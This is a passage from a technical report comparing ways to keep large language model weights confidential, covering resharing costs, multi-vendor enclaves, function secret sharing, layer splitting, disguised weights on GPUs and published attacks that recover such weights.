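Xu and colleagues measured how long a committee takes to reshare 1,000 stored entries after removing an enclave. Resharing took 2.4 seconds with four TDX enclaves and 36 seconds with 31. A mixed committee of seven took 5.5 seconds, compared with 4.2 for seven TDX enclaves. These times are short enough that a group of keyholders could manage the keys to a thousand models this way.

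Resharing a model with 70 billion weights would take four TDX enclaves over five years if each weight were one entry and the time grew in proportion to the number of entries. Packing 128 values into each entry would reduce this to 15 days, if larger entries took no longer. The real time could be lower, since some of the 2.4 seconds may be a fixed overhead. But each test machine had only 32 gigabytes of memory, and one share of every weight takes 560 gigabytes.

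The MPC results are limited in the same way. None of the tasks tested involved a language model. TeeDAO's overhead was up to 18% for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and below 10% for most other tasks, such as encrypting data or finding the shortest path through a network. These percentages leave out the much larger slowdown from MPC itself, because Xu and colleagues compared TeeDAO with MPC outside enclaves.

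TeeDAO's method of checking shares is also unsuitable for weights. It uses Feldman's scheme, in which the dealer publishes values that let anyone compute gˢ for the secret s, where g is a public number. This is safe for a random 32-byte key, because there are too many possibilities to try. But a two-byte weight has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker could compute g to the power of each one and see which matches.

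*Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* pointed out long ago that designers of refresh protocols usually had keys in mind, and that refreshing large amounts of data would use substantial resources and cause significant downtime.

### Refreshing a whole model from random seeds

Three MPC enclaves with replicated shares could avoid most of this work by generating the random changes locally. A possible procedure is:

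1. The owner repairs or replaces any broken enclave. All three then attest to one another again and set up new encrypted connections.
2. Each enclave picks a random 32-byte seed and sends it to the other two. They combine the three seeds into one.
3. For every weight, each enclave uses the combined seed to generate two random numbers, and calculates a third that makes the total zero. It adds the appropriate two to its shares.
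4. Each pair of enclaves compares a fingerprint of the share they have in common, to confirm that they made the same changes.
5. The enclaves switch to the new shares between two tokens, then erase the old shares and the seeds.

The enclaves exchange only a few hundred bytes, plus the overhead of attestation and encryption. If they sent the random changes themselves, each would send 1.12 terabytes. They still have to generate that much random data locally. This would take 81 seconds at 13.9 gigabytes per second, the speed at which Asad and Grunseid's test machine decrypted data on one core, and several cores could share the work. Nobody appears to have tested such a refresh on a large language model.

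The enclaves have to derive the changes to their shares from new seeds. They already share seeds for masking their multiplications, but an attacker who read enclave A's memory may have A's copies. If the enclaves reused those seeds, the attacker could update the stolen shares too.

Erasing the old shares is difficult if an enclave keeps an encrypted backup on the operator's disks, because the operator can copy the backup before the enclave deletes it. The enclave therefore has to encrypt each new set of shares with a new key and erase the previous key. It also needs protection against an operator who restores an old backup after a restart. Rezabek and colleagues left this protection out of their tests of threshold signing in enclaves, so their timings don't include it.

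## Are there workable designs between the two?

Dividing a model's layers among enclaves from different vendors is the most practical compromise for a large model. The model should run at close to normal speed, and an attacker who breaks one enclave gets only the weights it holds. The other designs either keep much of the delay of secret-shared inference or let an attacker get the model by breaking one piece of hardware.

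| Design | What one broken enclave or chip reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves from several vendors jointly prepare masks and keys | Nothing | MPC for every token, plus much more work to prepare the keys |
| Small chips do the nonlinear steps | Intermediate values, which can be enough to work out weights | MPC for every matrix product |
| Each vendor's enclave runs some of the layers | That enclave's layers | A few short messages per token |
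| Ordinary GPUs hold disguised weights, and an enclave holds the secret | The whole model | Extra work in the enclave, and a disguise that may fail on its own |
| Several enclaves run copies and compare results | Everything the broken copy holds | Several times the hardware |

### Enclaves that only prepare keys

Function secret sharing needs a dealer, and a dealer that colludes with one computing enclave can recover the model. Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, split the dealer's job among several vendors. Their system, Otak, runs on two clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. The model's owner gives each cloud one share of every weight, and the user does the same with each input. Ordinary machines hold these shares and run the model. Each cloud also has three enclaves, one from each of three vendors, which only prepare the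 keys for nonlinear steps:

1. The two enclaves from each vendor, one in each cloud, agree on a secret seed. Both can then generate the same random numbers without exchanging more messages.
2. Each vendor's pair generates one random number. The mask for a hidden value is the sum of the three vendors' numbers, so no vendor's enclaves know the mask.
3. The three enclaves in each cloud run a small MPC protocol that turns their parts of the mask into function-secret-sharing keys.
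4. They give their own cloud's ordinary machines one of the two keys. When a request arrives, those machines use the keys without any help from the enclaves.

Step 3 would normally be slow because it would expand the random seeds behind each key inside MPC. In Otak, each enclave instead expands a piece of the seed on its own processor, which cut the traffic between enclaves from 1.6 megabytes to 60 kilobytes.

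The ordinary machines themselves generate the random numbers for matrix products, using another cryptographic method. The enclaves therefore never hold the masks that cover the weights, whereas a single dealer would.

In Otak, breaking one enclave reveals nothing. The security proof covers an attacker who controls all of one cloud's ordinary machines and both enclaves from one vendor, but only if the attacker follows the protocol (the semi-honest model). The two clouds hold the only two shares of the weights outside any enclave, so an intruder who gets into both has the whole model. An owner who doesn't trust the clouds would have to put the machines that do the computation in enclaves too.

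Otak's enclaves run fewer than 1,300 lines of code, compared with 19,000 and 38,000 lines in two systems that run the whole model inside an enclave. A smaller program is easier to check and gives an attacker fewer bugs to exploit.

Otak also cost 5.4 to 385 times less money to run than earlier two-party systems, because it sends much less data between clouds. Cloud providers charge for data that leaves their network and usually not for data that stays inside it. For ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, Otak sent 60 megabytes per prediction, while an earlier system called DELPHI sent 6 gigabytes. Otak used up to 14.2 times as much processor time as the earlier systems. It was faster than the two that also keep the weights split, but took up to 10.2 times as long as DELPHI, which leaves the weights in plaintext on one server.

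Nawaz and colleagues approximated a three-vendor design with two Intel SGX machines and an ordinary AMD one, because the clouds offered only SGX at the time. The price of 1,000 ResNet-32 predictions rose from $10.68 with one vendor to $55.94 with this setup.

Otak's tests covered only small image and speech models, and a large language model has far more nonlinear steps. In the 70-billion-weight example, the feed-forward activation function applies to 28,672 numbers in each of 80 layers, or 2.3 million numbers per token. Even for the simplest activation function, Otak needs 337 kilobytes of traffic inside the clouds and 5.8 milliseconds of processor time for each number. That comes to about 770 gigabytes and 3.7 hours of processor time per token, before counting softmax or normalisation. Many processors could share the work, and newer protocols would reduce it. Still, Otak's enclaves used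 about seven times as much processor time to generate a typical key jointly as one enclave would use to generate it alone.

In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) instead put a complete dealer in each server. Their design, VIGOR-DFA, adds a small trusted module beside the GPU. The module generates keys where the GPU needs them, so no one has to send or store them. It also checks the GPU's work, which provides malicious security. For BERT-Base, a small language model, they estimate 3.83 seconds per query. The prepared material sent over the network falls to under a megabyte, compared with 37.6 gigabytes for a similar design with an outside dealer. These figures come from a performance model, not a finished chip.

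Each module knows the masks and also receives the masked values, so an attacker who broke one module could read the prompts and unmask any weights held in shares. Using a different vendor for each module would increase this risk, because breaking either vendor's module would be enough. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their design moves trust to the modules without removing it. They also point out that a module able to unmask a value could compute on it directly. They estimate that direct computation would take 3.82 seconds, practically the same as using function secret sharing.

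### Small chips for the nonlinear steps

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Lightweight Trusted Hardware* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) describes STAMP, a system that computes directly on unmasked values. Three parties hold replicated shares of the model and multiply matrices by MPC, much as in PUMA. Each party also has a small security chip, similar to the one that guards encryption keys in a laptop.

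To apply an activation function, the parties mask their shares and send them to one of the chips. The chip removes the masks, adds up the shares, applies the function and splits the result into new shares. This calculation is simple enough in plaintext for even a slow chip. Exponentials are harder, so the parties do most of that work outside the chip. Because exp(a + b + c) = exp(a)·exp(b)·exp(c), each party can compute exponentials from its own shares, and the chip then multiplies the results.

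This replaces the slowest part of MPC, the nonlinear steps. When Huang and colleagues profiled AlexNet, an older image classifier, those steps took 95% of the time under MPC, compared with 15% in plaintext. With GPUs and a long-distance connection, STAMP ran 4 to 63 times as fast as earlier MPC systems, although the chip was an 84-megahertz microcontroller. The largest gain was on a small transformer, where a batch of 128 inputs took 5 seconds instead of 321.

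STAMP is still much slower than an enclave on larger networks. It took 148 seconds to run ResNet18 on a batch of 128 images, even with a faster chip, while a single SGX enclave took 8 seconds. The link to the chip could also become a bottleneck. For the 70-billion-weight model, the 2.3 million activation inputs per token take up 18 megabytes at eight bytes each. The slow chip's connection carries 15 megabytes per second, so reading the inputs for each token would take 1.2 seconds.

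A compromised chip could be almost as damaging as a compromised inference enclave, even though the chip never holds any weights. Suppose one chip handles both the normalisation before a feed-forward matrix and the activation function after it. An attacker inside that chip would see every input vector to the matrix and the matching output. With 8,192 independent pairs, the attacker could solve for the matrix using ordinary algebra, and about 17 answers of 500 tokens would supply that many. Buying the chips from three vendors wouldn't prevent this, because one chip would still see the complete value at each step.

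STAMP can tolerate one malicious party out of three, but only if no one breaks a chip. Huang and colleagues argue that trusting a small security chip is safer than trusting a large processor. The chip doesn't run other people's software, so an attacker can't spy on it from a neighbouring program. It also has no external memory that a device like the one in TEE.fail could tap. But small chips have had flaws too, and the paper cites research suggesting that attackers can recover keys from them by measuring how long operations take.

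### Dividing the layers among vendors

A simpler option is to give each enclave some of the layers in plaintext. In the 80-layer example, vendor A's enclave could run the first 27 layers, B's the next 27 and C's the last 26. Each enclave would hold about 23 billion weights. A would send its output vector to B, B would send its output vector to C, and C would pick the token and send it back to A.

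This needs very little communication. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 16 kilobytes, so the two transfers add up to 33 kilobytes per token, compared with about 1.1 gigabytes for secret-shared inference. Distance also matters much less, because each token needs three messages instead of thousands. With enclaves up to 1,000 kilometres apart and 5 milliseconds per message, this would add 15 milliseconds per token, or 7.5 seconds to a 500-token answer. The enclaves also store only one copy of the model between them, in its normal format.

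Breaking one enclave gives the attacker a third of the weights. The table uses the earlier illustrative assumption that each vendor independently has a 0.1 chance of being broken each year.

| Vendors broken in a year | Chance | Weights lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | None |
| One | 0.243 | One third |
| Two | 0.027 | Two thirds |
| Three | 0.001 | All |

The chance of losing the whole model falls from 0.1 with a single vendor to 0.001, but the chance of losing at least some of it rises to 0.271. On average, the owner loses a tenth of the weights per year either way. Dividing the layers is therefore worthwhile only if a thief who steals a third of the model gets much less than a third of its value.

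That is probably true of a model trained from scratch. Such a model can't produce an answer with 53 of its layers missing, so the thief would have to train replacements that work with the stolen part. It is less likely to be true of a model adapted from a public one, because the thief can fill the gaps with the public version's layers. Qin and Gu (2025) note in *MVTEE* that developers often adapt a public model by retraining only some of its final layers. In that case, the enclave that holds those layers has nearly everything worth stealing.

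An attacker who breaks A and C would also see every vector that goes into B's layers and every vector that comes out. These vectors would be excellent data for training a substitute for B, so losing two parts could be almost as bad as losing all three.

Dividing the model's layers among vendors works well with threshold release. The owner can encrypt each part with a separate key, and the keyholders can release a part only to an enclave from the vendor assigned to it. A forged report for a vendor A enclave would unlock only A's layers, whereas it would unlock the whole model if the keyholders accepted any approved vendor for any part. As with secret-shared inference, the enclaves would also need GPUs from different makers.

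No one appears to have measured this design with a large language model and several vendors. Qin and Gu split each of seven small image models across enclaves on Intel processors. Running three parts in sequence increased the time per image by 1.7% to 62.2%. Throughput recovered when they processed several images at once, with each part starting on the next image while the others finished the last. The relative overhead should be lower for a large language model, because it does much more computation between transfers.

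ETHGlobal's *TeeTee* describes a three-day hackathon project that split a language model's layers between two enclaves. Its developers wanted to get around memory limits and share hosting costs, and they ran both enclaves on one company's platform. The project shows that the method can work, but not how fast it is or how well it protects the weights.

### Disguised weights on ordinary GPUs

Some researchers let an unprotected GPU do the matrix products on disguised weights, while an enclave does the nonlinear steps and keeps the secret needed to decode the GPU's results. For example, the owner could shuffle the columns of each weight matrix. The GPU would then return the correct numbers out of order, and the enclave would reorder them.

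Most of these schemes are for phones and other devices with small enclaves, but they could also help an owner who wants to use GPUs without a confidential mode. They can be fast. *LoRO* (Xiong et al.) reports an average latency of 1.49 times normal, compared with 112 times when the enclave ran the whole model.

Breaking the enclave exposes all the weights, because the operator already has them in disguised form and needs only the secret to decode them. These schemes therefore provide no protection if the vendor's enclave is broken. They also add the risk that an attacker might recover the weights from their disguised form without attacking the enclave.

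A completely random mask would prevent that. If the GPU multiplied a vector by W + R, where R is a random matrix, the enclave could subtract the vector's product with R to get the right answer. But computing that product takes as much work as multiplying by W, so using the GPU would save the enclave no computation. Secret-shared inference avoids this problem by giving R to another enclave with its own GPUs. A scheme with only one enclave has to use a mask that takes little computation to remove, and several recent attacks exploit the patterns this leaves.

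In systems such as TransLinkGuard, the enclave adds random noise to a vector before sending it to the GPU and later subtracts the noise's effect. Calculating that effect for new noise each time would be too slow, so a common shortcut is to compute a small set of noise vectors and their effects in advance, then combine them in random proportions for each request.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this noise isn't random enough. With ten stored vectors, the noise on a vector of 8,192 numbers can vary in only ten directions, so an attacker who records enough requests can separate the noise from the data. The attack recovered the secret shuffling and the weights, even though the researchers assumed that the enclave was perfectly secure. It took about six minutes for one layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama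 3, so all 32 layers would take around three hours. It also worked on models with up to 405 billion weights.

The same flaw affects some integrity checks. Soter and TSQP mix test inputs with real ones to catch a GPU that returns false results, but they build the tests from a small fixed set of vectors. Saini and colleagues were able to tell the tests from the real inputs. A GPU that did the same could process the tests correctly and falsify all other results.

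Other schemes have gone through several rounds of attack and repair. In 2025, *Game of Arrows* broke schemes that shuffle or rescale columns and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak. In 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues broke ArrowCloak, LoRO and TSQP in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

They found that seven published schemes use only four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a mask with a simple repeating structure. None of these mixes the columns together, so each disguised column still points largely in the same direction as the original. The attack, called Collapse, combines this leftover information with the public model the owner started from and a small amount of training data. It builds a substitute that performs nearly as well on the owner's task, though it doesn't recover the exact weights.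 The tests used models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

Collapse relies on a public ancestor of the model, so a model without one would be harder to copy this way. That wouldn't make the disguise safe, because the attack by Saini and colleagues needs no public model. Zhou and colleagues also propose new operations that mix columns and rows, which reduced the substitute's average accuracy to what an attacker could achieve without seeing the disguised weights. They tested the defence only against their original attack, not one adapted to defeat it, and don't claim it is secure in general.

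Shuffling fails in some MPC systems too. To save time, these systems let the client compute the nonlinear steps in plaintext, but shuffle the values first so that the client can't tell which is which. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, found that an attacker can match up the values from two very similar requests, because shuffling moves the numbers without changing them. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess the right order, which would be hopeless because a vector of 100 numbers has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

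One attack used about a dollar's worth of queries to recover close approximations of the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The recovered rows and columns were in a different order from the original, but the model worked the same way. The attacked systems don't use enclaves, but the result suggests that speeding up secret-shared inference by sending shuffled values to an unprotected machine could expose the weights.

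*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a stronger disguise. It mixes columns together as well as shuffling them, so it may avoid the weakness that Collapse exploits. It also lets disguised values pass through several layers in a row before they return to the enclave, which makes it up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes. The paper reports robust security, but Zhou and colleagues didn't include SLIM in their analysis. Several schemes of this kind looked secure until someone designed an attack for them, so an owner shouldn't rely on SLIM for valuable weights until other researchers have tried to break it.

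### Copies that check one another

Different enclaves can also run the same computation and compare the results. In MVTEE, Qin and Gu divide a model into parts and run several versions of selected parts, each in its own enclave. The versions use different machine-learning software or calculate the same result in different ways. A separate monitor enclave compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences, and can stop the service if they disagree.

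This protects against bugs and faults that affect only one version. For example, the FrameFlip attack corrupts a model's answers by changing a single bit in a particular mathematics library. A version that uses another library still gives the right answer, so the monitor detects the difference. However, with three versions of one of the model's five parts, images processed one at a time took 19 to 129% longer than with the original model.

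Comparing outputs doesn't stop an attacker from stealing the weights, because reading them leaves every answer unchanged. Extra copies make such theft easier. If an owner ran a full copy on each of three vendors' hardware and accepted the majority answer, an attacker would have to break two vendors to control the answer but only one to get the weights. With the same 0.1 chance per vendor, the yearly chance is 0.028 for controlling the answer and 0.271 for getting the weights. MVTEE currently runs only on Intel's SGX and TDX, so it would not separate the vendors anyway.
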